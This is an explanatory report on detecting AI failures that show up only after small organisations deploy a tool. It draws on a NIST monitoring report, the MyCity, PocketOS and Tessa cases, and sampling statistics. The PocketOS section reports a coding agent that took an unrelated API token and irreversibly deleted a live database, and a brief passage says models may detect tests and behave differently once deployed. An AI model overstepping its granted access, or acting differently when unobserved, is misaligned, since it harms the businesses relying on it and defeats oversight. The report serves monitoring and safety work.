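# Detecting harmful AI behaviour that appears only when small organisations use it

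## Why some AI failures appear only in use, and why small organisations miss them

AI tools now answer customers' questions, take notes in clinics and draft letters for law practices. The companies that make these tools test them before release by asking prepared questions, hiring people to provoke bad answers, and comparing each version with the previous one. These tests catch many failures, but others appear only after a small organisation, such as a dental practice or a food bank, starts using the tool with its own records and the people it serves. Organisations of this size often have nobody whose job is to notice such failures.

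The company that makes or sells an AI tool is its provider, and the organisation that uses the tool in its own work is the deployer. The EU's AI Act uses both words in roughly these senses. More than two organisations can be involved. For example, a software firm may rent a language model from a large AI laboratory, build a booking assistant with it, and sell the assistant to hairdressers. The hairdresser is then the deployer, and may never learn whose model the assistant uses.

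A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of an AI system before it goes into real use, and post-deployment monitoring is any measurement after that. An incident is an event in which using the system leads to harm, for example when a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline and the tenant loses the right to appeal.

A small organisation here means a firm, practice, clinic or charity with fewer than 250 staff, and usually fewer than 50. These numbers follow the EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which also limits turnover or balance sheet. The limit is €2 million for a micro-enterprise, which has fewer than 10 staff, and €10 million for a small enterprise, which has fewer than 50. A medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A company of 200 people may well have an IT department,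 but a company of six relies on whichever employee is best with computers.

### What tests before release leave out

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) attribute failures that appear only in use to the settings in which systems are tested. Evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. Five things in particular can make a system that tested well behave badly in a shop.

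A failure may appear only in use because it is rare. If a booking assistant swaps the day and month for one caller in 20,000, even a careful provider will probably miss the error in a test of 2,000 calls. AI systems also often give different answers to the same input, so one correct answer in testing doesn't show that the system will answer the same question correctly for a customer.

Other failures depend on the deployer's own data and the software around the tool. The provider tests with sample records, but the deployer connects the tool to a price list, a calendar and ten years of email. A garage's assistant can quote a customer last year's price for new brakes because the old spreadsheet is still in the shared folder, even though nothing is wrong with the model. Rao and colleagues point out that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that are the most common way to evaluate AI,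 do not currently measure a model inside a larger workflow like this. Regulation is strict in medicine, yet Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that a significant number of the AI medical devices with US authorisation lack validation at more than one site.

Failures can also come from what people do with the output. A charity's caseworker may send a drafted letter without reading to the end, or a receptionist may treat a suggested priority as a decision. An accuracy score does not measure these failures because scoring ends before the person acts. Balendran and colleagues give the example of an AI system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Researchers studied how nurses at several clinics in Thailand used its predictions to make decisions, and how the system affected patients. Studies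 like this are much less common than checks of a system's predictions against labelled photographs.

The model or its surroundings can also change after release. Providers update their products, sometimes without the deployer knowing, and an assistant that used to pass refund requests to staff may start granting them itself. Statisticians also distinguish a change in the questions, such as when a shop starts to get enquiries in Polish, from a change in the right answers, such as when the government raises a tax threshold and an accountant's assistant keeps giving the old one. Earlier test results have little bearing on either kind of change, and the second is harder to spot because the questions look the same as before.

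The remaining reason is that a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Test questions often carry signs of what they are, such as placeholder names or a scenario too neat to be real. An assistant might refuse to reveal the address of a "Jane Doe" in a test and then give a real customer's address to a plausible caller. Rao and colleagues report that models have sometimes detected that they were being evaluated. The researchers suspect, but do not conclude, that models therefore behave differently once deployed, and they do not estimate how much harm this might do in ordinary business use. For a hairdresser's booking assistant, stale price lists are probably the bigger worry. But if the effect is real, providers cannot fix it by running more tests of the same sort, because those tests would carry the same signs.

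### How far the practice of monitoring has come

All five reasons support measuring AI behaviour after release, and the NIST report AI 800-4 describes how well developed that practice was when the report came out in March 2026. Its authors are current or former NIST staff, most of them from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers that either described monitoring in a real setting or improved the methods for it. In April and May 2025 the centre held three workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The authors expanded the collection to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

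The result is six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the output is of high quality and the system is transparent to the people who deal with it
- security: whether the system is open to attack or misuse
- compliance: whether it meets laws, standards and guidelines
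- large-scale impacts: whether it has wide effects on human flourishing

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that human-factors monitoring may be relatively underexplored. If so, there is little research on the failures that a small organisation is likely to meet, where a tired person accepts a wrong answer.

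The report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and how to respond to an anomaly. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but each uses its own criteria, and one participant complained that knowledge of incidents depends heavily on news coverage. A wrong dosage reminder from a village pharmacy's chatbot is unlikely to make the news. The report also lists as a barrier that monitoring depends on the particular use, so a measure that works for one deployer may be worthless to another.

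This evidence comes from invited experts and published papers. It is about what practitioners find difficult and does not establish how often deployed systems fail.

### What is different about a small organisation

Small organisations use AI less than large ones do, but their use is growing fast. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, but that figure is already out of date. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the share among German firms with at least 10 employees rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in a year.

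Some national statistics offices break down their figures on AI use by company size. The Dutch figures are in CBS's *Companies using AI above all for marketing or sales*, and the Latvian ones are in Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). The Irish office, CSO, and the British office, ONS, publish similar series. In the Dutch figures, small companies have 10 to 49 people and medium-sized ones have 50 to 249.

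| Share of firms using AI | Under 10 people | Small | Medium | Large | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2025 (provisional) | 14% | 27% | 45% | 66% | CBS |
| Ireland, 2025 | – | 17.2% | 28.6% | 57.7% | CSO |
| Latvia, 2026 | – | 15.3% | 28.8% | 62.9% | Centrālā statistikas pārvalde |
| United Kingdom, June 2026 | 28% | – | – | 49% | ONS |

The surveys differ in date and wording, so it is better to compare firm sizes within each row than to compare rows. In every row, smaller firms use AI less than larger ones, and *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found SMEs behind larger companies in every European country studied. AI use in small firms is still not marginal. In the Netherlands, 17% of all firms with two or more people use AI, close to the 14% among the very smallest, because most firms are very small. These figures imply that more than half of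 the Dutch firms that use AI have fewer than ten people.

A European Commission opinion poll found a higher figure. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* reports that 42% of SMEs and mid-caps (companies somewhat above the SME limit) use AI or algorithmic management (software that allocates or supervises work), and another 21% plan to. The poll's question was broader, which may explain part of the gap. According to the poll, most of this use is limited and experimental.

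Each small firm sees very few cases of a rare failure. In an invented example, 200 small firms use the same customer-service assistant, and each has 40 AI conversations a day over 250 working days, or 10,000 a year. A failure that occurs once in 20,000 conversations would appear about once every two years at any one firm, but about 100 times a year across all 200. An owner who sees it once will most likely blame bad luck or a confused customer.

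Small organisations also tend to buy their tools ready-made, which splits the evidence between the provider and the deployer. The provider may hold the records of what the tool wrote, while the deployer finds out what happened next, such as a complaint, a missed appointment or a refund. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers knew how people were using their models only if a deployer learned this through monitoring or from customers and passed it on. Even when both sides are willing to share what they have, the law can prevent it, since activity logs may contain personal data that nobody may share without consent.

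Some use leaves no record with either of them. Workshop participants discussing larger enterprises told NIST that employees who have an approved AI tool may still use a personal account for certain questions, and that not knowing who uses which system is an obstacle to monitoring. A firm of eight may have no approved tool, so all of its AI use happens through personal accounts. Adoption surveys probably undercount such cases, because the person who fills in the form does not know about them.

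The most recent figures on AI failures and governance come from the British Standards Institution (BSI). *Human by Design* (2026) cites BSI's wider research on AI failure, which found that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year and 38% have an AI governance programme, meaning some set of rules on who may use AI for what and who is responsible for it. BSI sets standards and also sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in the gap it describes between failures and governance. The 75% can only include failures that somebody noticed, so an organisation with no way of noticing them would be counted in the other 25%.

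Figures by organisation size are scarcer and a year older. BSI's 2025 survey found that 24% of organisations overall, and 34% of large enterprises, had an AI governance programme. In Britain, the trade publication SecurityBrief UK reported, 29% of all businesses and 14% of small ones had one. *BSI warns of AI governance crisis*, from AI, Data & Analytics Network, reports that 32% of organisations in the BSI survey had a process for logging problems with AI tools and 29% had one for managing AI incidents. Neither figure is broken down by size, but if small firms trail here as they do on governance, perhaps one in six or seven keeps any log of problems. This is a rough inference, and formal programmes are an imperfect guide to whether a firm notices failures, since an owner who reads every chatbot transcript each week would still answer "no" to most of these questions.

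Other polls suggest that organisations of every size are poorly prepared for AI incidents. About one German company in ten has procedures for security incidents that involve AI (dpa-AFX, *Firmen zumeist nicht speziell für KI-Angriffe gewappnet*, 2026). ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, found that 71% of organisations had never rehearsed their response to an AI incident (Mascellino, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, 2026). An unprepared large company can at least assign someone to the work quickly, but a clinic with one doctor and two nurses would have to take the time from patients.

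### The same problem in medicine

Drug safety specialists have long dealt with harms that tests before sale cannot reveal. Balendran and colleagues explain that the studies developers run before a drug's approval generally include no more than 3,000 people, and tend to leave out older and younger patients, people with several illnesses, and people who take other medicines. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not occur in such a study. Regulators and manufacturers therefore keep monitoring the drug once it is on sale, in a larger and more varied population and over a longer time. This work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines on the market is called pharmacovigilance. Patients, carers, health workers and manufacturers can all report a suspected reaction. Regulators collect the reports in shared databases and may use them to change a drug's label or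 remove it from sale. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a provider can change a model overnight, while a tablet keeps its formula after approval, and no prescription records who has used a chatbot. But a family doctor's practice is also a small organisation. The doctor may see a particular reaction once in a career and have no way to tell whether the drug caused it, and her report becomes useful when the regulator can compare it with many others.

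## Deciding which harms to watch for and where each leaves a trace

A firm that wants to monitor an AI tool must decide where to look before it has seen any harm. The choice matters because monitoring finds only harms that leave a trace in the records it covers. For example, an owner could read every chatbot transcript without finding out that the booking software had deleted appointments.

Harms fall into four kinds according to where the trace appears:

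- in the output, meaning the text or recommendation that the tool produces, such as a false statement about refunds
- in the action log, the record of what the software did, such as deleting a file or sending a payment
- only in later results, such as lost income or a wrong treatment
- only when someone compares many organisations

Harm that shows only in later results is easy to miss because each piece of advice can look sensible. In one experiment in Kenya, business owners who were already struggling did worse after getting advice from an AI assistant, and the damage showed in their accounts. Invented court citations each look like one lawyer's mistake until somebody compares filings from many courts.

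The provider usually holds the output and the deployer the results, while the action log may be split between the AI tool and the systems it operates. Comparing organisations requires an outside party, such as the provider, a trade association or a regulator. One failure can also leave several traces. If an assistant wrongly grants refunds, the error appears first in its output, then as a payment in the log, then as lower profit that month in the accounts, and the firm loses least if it catches the error in the output.

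### Unlawful advice from New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it ordinary questions. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it answered that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for landlords.

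Little evidence survives of what the city had tested. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), when the city's auditors asked, the office that built the chatbot gave them a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary did not have enough detail to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

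In real use, the people asking the questions did not know the answers. An owner who is unsure whether she may keep part of the tips cannot easily tell a confident wrong answer from a right one. At a panel discussion in March 2024, the city's commissioner for small businesses said that the chatbot had "garnered trust". It may well have, since its users had no easy way to catch its errors.

The journalists published their findings about six months after the launch. The city then added warnings and changed some answers, but Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, and it stayed up for another 22 months. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" while looking for budget savings. A member of his transition team had read the press coverage and proposed the cut. By 4 February 2026 the city had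 taken the chatbot down.

The chatbot's answers would have shown the problem sooner if somebody who knew the law had read them. If the city had sent 20 answers a week about wages, cash and housing to the departments that enforce those rules, they would probably have found the errors within weeks. Waiting for harm to appear in later outcomes would have been much slower, because a waiter who loses part of his tips has no reason to suspect that his employer asked a chatbot. The Markup documented wrong answers but did not trace any particular fine or lost wage to them.

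The city collected user ratings of the chatbot's answers, but these ratings do not measure how often the chatbot was wrong, because a user who leaves no rating may be satisfied, misled or in a hurry. In July and August 2025 users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The technology office divided the negative ratings by all the questions and put negative feedback at about 2%, while the auditors divided them by the number of ratings and got 71%.

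The two sides also disagreed about accuracy. The office claimed a rate of more than 95%, but the auditors found that it would have been between 84.8% and 92.7% in August 2025 if the office had counted every question asked. The office's weekly report for that month recorded no inconsistent answers, but when the auditors asked the same question about business waste twice, the chatbot first replied that it had no information and then gave a detailed answer.

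### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs code by itself) was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

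The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials. It searched for an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to make the hosting company, Railway, delete a storage volume, which took nine seconds. The volume contained the live database that the rental firms depended on, along with its backups.

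Several safeguards were supposed to prevent this. Crane's project settings gave the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. When Crane complained publicly, Railway's chief executive replied that this should not be possible and that "We have evals for this", meaning tests. But these precautions did not cover the token, which Crane had created to manage web addresses without knowing that it could also delete data.

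Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens were available, but that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane says customers could not limit a token's powers at all. Both agree that the deletion ran immediately. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to deletions sent by software, which had none at the time.

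Crane noticed and wrote to Railway within ten minutes. His customers, car rental firms, found out on Saturday morning, when people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He believed at the time that three months of data were gone, but Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the company recovered it two days later. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss, but the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page mentions the recovery.

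The earliest warning would have been in the action log, because the agent took a credential from an unrelated file before it deleted anything. Someone reading the log that evening would have been hours too late, and someone watching the screen would have had only seconds to react. Only an automatic rule that blocked the command or held it for approval could have been fast enough. For fast, destructive actions, a log is mainly useful for repair and diagnosis, and prevention depends on limited access and a way to undo mistakes.

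The log is also better evidence than the agent's later explanation to Crane, in which it listed the rules it had broken. A language model writes such an explanation when asked, and the explanation may not match what caused the earlier behaviour.

Railway, the hosting company, may be able to see a pattern of harm that PocketOS could not. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports asking Railway's built-in AI agent to look into a connection error. The customer says the agent deleted the database and set up an empty one. A single unverified post about a different agent proves little, but if several customers had similar experiences, only Railway would be in a position to connect them.

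### Tessa after its software changed

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. A company now called Cass ran the software. The original Tessa replied with sentences that people had written in advance.

The researchers tested this version more thoroughly than a small charity could test most products it buys. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, January 2022) describes how they read the chatbot's conversations with real users every month from December 2019 to May 2020. They covered 52,129 user comments and found replies that could do harm. When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated her on her hard work. The team rewrote such replies. They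 found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments they read from 10 March 2020 onwards.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) also reported encouraging results, from a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen somewhat more among women who used Tessa than among women on a waiting list. The Tessa users' odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high.

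NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder says that the charity's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive says that nobody told the charity and that it would have refused.

Warnings came from people who knew the field. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over crisps. The wording soon disappeared, and Cass and the researchers disagree about who had written it. Cass also recalls a complaint in early 2023 about an answer from the new feature, though NEDA's chief executive says she does not know which event this was. After NEDA announced in spring 2023 that it would close its telephone helpline, a helpline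 volunteer asked Tessa some of callers' common questions and got unrelated links, KFF Health News reports.

In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people like her. During the exchange, Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots and about seven months after the first complaint.

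NEDA's chief executive told VentureBeat that such messages made up 0.1% of more than 25,000, during a surge of traffic that she blamed on people trying to trick the chatbot. Even by the charity's figures, that is about 25 messages. The percentage is also a poor measure of the risk to someone who asks about dieting, since most messages were probably about something else.

The obvious way to find the problem sooner was to read the transcripts regularly. The earlier review had taken the whole team no more than 60 hours over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings. In an article published a month before Tessa went onto the charity's website, Chan and colleagues advised continuing the review even after the program was "finalized", because a later change could introduce new faults.

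An automatic check might have taken even less work. Tessa was supposed to use only prewritten sentences, so a simple program could have compared each reply with the approved list and flagged anything new. The lead developer noticed the problem without such a program when she saw Maxwell's screenshots, and told WMAR that someone seemed to have turned on a feature with "ChatGPT-like functionality". Until then, nobody who knew the original script seems to have been checking the replies regularly.

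### Were these organisations simply careless?

One could object that monitoring is unnecessary because careful testing before release would have prevented all three failures. The objection is strongest for MyCity. The journalists found the errors with basic questions, and a few dozen test questions about well-known city laws would have found them too. Fortune (2024) reports that Los Angeles was more cautious, selecting its chatbots' content closely and using no large language model. NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quotes the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, who called New York's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

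Even so, one round of tests would not have been enough. The auditors found that the chatbot's answers changed depending on whether a question said "NYC" or "nyc", and that it failed on a clumsily worded question about summer camps but handled a tidier version. The city also kept updating the information behind the chatbot, so a good result in 2023 would have been weak evidence about its answers in 2025. The city left the chatbot running for 22 months while it knew about the problem, a delay that no test could have shortened.

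PocketOS made some careless mistakes, but they have little to do with testing the AI. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit that gives security advice, both blame the agent's access to the live system. Crane says nobody meant to give it that access. Still, an ordinary security review could have found a powerful token in a readable file and the lack of a recent backup stored elsewhere.

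Tests of the agent would probably have missed the danger. Cursor or Anthropic could have run thousands of coding tasks without encountering this token, because it existed only in PocketOS's files. PocketOS could have rehearsed the work on a separate machine, but a sensible rehearsal would have left out the live credentials that caused the accident.

With Tessa the objection mostly fails, because the researchers had tested the software before it changed. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence* cites the case as evidence that flaws can occur even after randomised trials. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that even the original version was never truly rule-based, because it used AI to choose a suitable reply, and that it was already giving inappropriate answers during the research. That is fair, but the researchers discovered those answers by reading conversations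 with real users, which is a form of monitoring. The faults also differed between versions, since the early one praised people at the wrong moment and the later one gave out calorie targets.

Part of the objection still holds. Cass could have tested the new feature before switching it on, and testers who asked about losing weight might have found the problem within minutes. If the charity did not know about the change, as it says, it could not have arranged such a test.

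### A list of harms for a ten-person firm

A small organisation can work out what to watch in an afternoon, with the people who actually use the tools in the room. Engineers use a much longer version of the same exercise, called failure mode and effects analysis. Five steps are enough for a small firm:

1. List every task that staff give to AI, including tasks they do through personal accounts. Next to each, write down what the tool can reach, such as customer records, passwords or the bank account.
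2. Write down the worst plausible result, meaning one that could happen on an ordinary bad day without an attacker or a string of coincidences.
3. Name the person who would notice. This has to be somebody who will see the trace and can tell that something is wrong.
4. Estimate how soon that person would notice, and whether the firm could still put things right by then.
5. Choose the trace that would show the problem earliest, and decide who will check it.

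The table applies these steps to an invented heating repair firm with ten staff. The times are illustrative guesses.

| Task given to the AI | Worst plausible result | Who would notice | How soon | Trace to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions on the website | Offers a customer who smells gas an appointment next week | The customer | Perhaps only after an explosion | Output: chats that mention gas or a smell |
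| Book and move visits | Cancels a whole day instead of moving one visit | The engineers | Next morning | Action log: visits cancelled that day |
| Draft quotes | Uses last year's boiler prices | The bookkeeper | Up to a month | Output: quotes against the current price list |
| Send payment reminders | Threatens customers who have already paid | Those customers | A few days | Action log: reminders sent, against bank payments |
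| Rank repair requests by urgency | Leaves a frail customer without heating for a week | The customer or a relative, if they ring | Several days | Later results: waiting times when the heating is off |
| Advise the owner on prices | Profit falls slowly | The accountant, who may blame the market | Up to a year | Later results: monthly profit per job |
| Look up servicing instructions | Gives a wrong setting for one boiler model | Probably nobody at the firm | Months, or never | Other firms: faults reported to the provider or trade association |

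The firm should deal with the gas enquiry first. It should take this task away from the AI and show a fixed message with the emergency number whenever someone mentions gas, because even a daily check of the transcripts could be too late. Monitoring works better for cancelled visits, because the office manager can look through the day's cancellations at four o'clock and ring the customers before they take the next morning off work.

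The firm alone can do less about the price advice or the boiler setting. If profit falls, the owner cannot easily tell whether the cause is the AI, a mild winter or a new competitor. If one boiler breaks down after a service, the engineer will probably suspect a fault in the boiler. The firm can still record which jobs involved AI advice, so that its records are of some use if the provider or a trade association later asks about them.

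Such a list depends on what the people writing it know. City officials could easily have written "tells an employer to break the law" next to MyCity, and eating disorder specialists could have written "gives dieting advice" next to Tessa. PocketOS would have had more trouble, because the natural answer for a task in the staging environment is "breaks the staging environment". This is why the first step also includes the question of what the tool can reach. Even then, Crane would have had to find out what the token could do.

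Before finishing the list, a firm should therefore ask the provider what the tool can do with the access it has and how the provider will announce changes to the software. When the software changes, the firm needs to review the affected rows again. If the provider will not promise notice, someone at the firm can ask the tool the same ten questions every Monday and compare the answers with last week's. This would not catch a rare fault, but it might reveal that a chatbot with prewritten replies has started to compose its own.

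## Working out how much use has to be observed

After choosing which traces to check, a firm has to decide how many conversations to check. If a week's transcripts contain no mistakes, the tool may be safe, or the week may have been too short for a rare failure to turn up. A small firm often has too few conversations to tell which. Combining the records of many firms helps, though less than one would expect from the total number of conversations.

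### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose an assistant has the same probability *p* of failing in every conversation. The probability that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of seeing a failure, and one who reads 3,000 has a 95% chance.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when nobody has seen a failure. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate *p* at which *n* conversations would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An owner who has read 300 chats without finding a mistake can be 95% confident that the assistant makes mistakes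 in fewer than 1 chat in 100. For 99% confidence, which may suit a dangerous failure such as a missed gas leak, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

The result is an upper limit, and the actual rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance favours using the rule to estimate the frequency of a side effect discovered only after the drug went on sale, and that this can make the side effect look more common than it is. For example, a reaction that affects one patient in a million would get a limit of 1 in 1,000 if it never appeared among 3,000 trial patients.

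The rule also works for part of the data, but gives a much weaker limit. If 60 of 3,000 faultless chats were in Polish, the limit for Polish is 3/60, or 1 in 20. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that average performance can hide a decline in one group of patients. Their paper is about models that predict diagnoses and risks, but a chatbot's average can hide bad answers in Polish too.

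Rare topics cause a similar difficulty. If one chat in 50 is about refunds, a firm needs 150,000 chats to collect 3,000 of them. The denominator (the amount of use behind a count of failures) should include only the chats in which the failure could have happened. A reviewer worried about refunds can save a lot of time by searching the transcripts for that topic and reading only those chats.

One failure is often too few to act on, because a single wrong price may be a typing error. Three similar errors suggest a pattern. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, a reviewer needs enough conversations to expect about 6.3 cases, which is roughly twice as many conversations as for at least one case. This figure comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, unrelated events.

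The World Health Organization (WHO) plans drug monitoring in much the same way. According to WHO's *A practical handbook on the pharmacovigilance of antimalarial medicines*, following 3,000 patients gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000. But a meaningful assessment usually needs at least three cases, and the chance of seeing that many is only 58%. WHO therefore aims for about 10,000 patients. It adds that a single serious event can be significant. The same applies to a single case in which a customer reports smelling gas and is given an appointment for next week.

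The table applies both thresholds to the invented group of 200 firms with 40 conversations a day each. All the figures are illustrative.

| Failure occurs once in | Conversations for a 95% chance of one case | One firm | 200 firms | Conversations for a 95% chance of three cases | One firm | 200 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 75 working days | under half a day | 6,300 | 158 working days | under a day |
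| 20,000 | 60,000 | 6 years | 8 working days | 126,000 | 13 years | 16 working days |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 years | 38 working days | 630,000 | 63 years | 79 working days |

A single firm can find the most common of these failures within a few months. It has little hope of finding the other two, which would take six and 30 years, because the provider will have changed the software many times by then.

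These times assume that somebody checks every conversation and recognises every failure. If the reviewer misses half the failures, the number of conversations needed doubles. Reading 3,000 conversations at a minute each takes 50 hours, which is a lot for one clinic but only 15 minutes each if 200 firms share the work. Showing that one tool fails more often than another usually takes even more data. Anyone who repeats the calculation every day on live data also needs a stricter threshold.

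### Why pooling helps less than this suggests

The 200 firms have 8,000 conversations a day between them, but conversations within a firm are too similar to count as separate tests. A garage's customers, for example, ask about the same few repairs, and the assistant answers them all from the same price list. After reading 50 of the garage's chats, a reviewer learns little from the next one and still knows nothing about how the assistant behaves at a florist.

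Medical researchers have the same problem when they study patients from a sample of clinics. They use the intra-cluster correlation, *r*, to measure how alike patients from the same clinic are. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines it as the variation between clusters, such as clinics, divided by the total variation between and within clusters. For conversations grouped by firm, *r* is 0 if two conversations from the same firm are no more alike than two from different firms, and 1 if every conversation in a firm turns out the same way, in which case a reviewer needs to read only one per firm.

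Suppose a reviewer takes *m* conversations from each firm. Each conversation overlaps, to the degree *r*, with the *m* − 1 others from that firm, so the variance of the average, a measure of its uncertainty, is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for unrelated conversations. This factor is called the design effect. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines it as the ratio of the two variances and calculates it for consultations with Australian family doctors. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of unrelated conversations that would be equally informative.

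For example, with 100 conversations from each of the 200 firms and an *r* of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 20,000 conversations carry as much information as about 3,400 independent ones. If none of them contained a failure, the rule of three would give a limit of roughly 1 in 1,100 instead of 1 in 6,700. This is a rough guide, because the design effect describes the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures.

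Reading more conversations from the same firms soon adds little. With the same *r*, 15 conversations from each firm, or 3,000 in all, give about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Even reading every conversation the 200 firms ever have would give no more than 4,000 would, which is 200 divided by 0.05. When reading is expensive, it's better to take a few conversations from many firms. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes a survey in Vermont and nearby areas that used a similar approach. It collected laboratory data on about 121 patients per practice, because extra patients cost little, but sampled only 14 or 15 per practice for the more expensive interviews.

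The value of 0.05 is an assumption. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives estimates of *r* for 39 patient characteristics, and notes that published estimates vary, perhaps because the populations and settings differ. It would be better for a provider to estimate *r* from its own records, separately for each kind of failure. A failure that depends on how customers phrase a question may be spread evenly across firms, while one caused by a particular calendar program will be concentrated in the few firms that use it.

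The correction matters for conclusions about the whole group. An owner who only wants to know how often the assistant fails in her own shop can use her own chats without the correction.

### Choosing pilot firms for variety

Pooling works worst when a failure occurs only with an unusual set-up. Suppose only 2 of the 200 firms use an old calendar program that makes the assistant confuse the day and the month. If the provider picks 20 firms at random for a pilot, the chance of leaving out both is 180/200 × 179/199, or about 81%, however long the pilot runs.

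The results could still look very reassuring. In 75 working days the 20 firms would have 60,000 conversations, and if none contained the failure, the provider would conclude from the rule of three that the rate was below 1 in 20,000. But if the assistant gets the date wrong in 1 of every 100 conversations at the two firms with the old calendar, the average rate across all 200 firms is 1 in 10,000, and each of the two has about 100 wrong bookings a year. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of these two firms, the provider would have to pick 155 of the 200 at random.

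Choosing the firms deliberately can reduce the number that have to be observed. The provider can ask each firm which calendar and payment systems it uses, what languages its customers write in and what the assistant is allowed to do, then make sure the pilot includes every answer at least once. Four calendars, three languages and five trades make 60 combinations, too many for a pilot of 20 firms to cover. But five well-chosen firms may cover each calendar, language and trade at least once. The provider can give the other 15 places to combinations that look risky and to a few firms picked at random.

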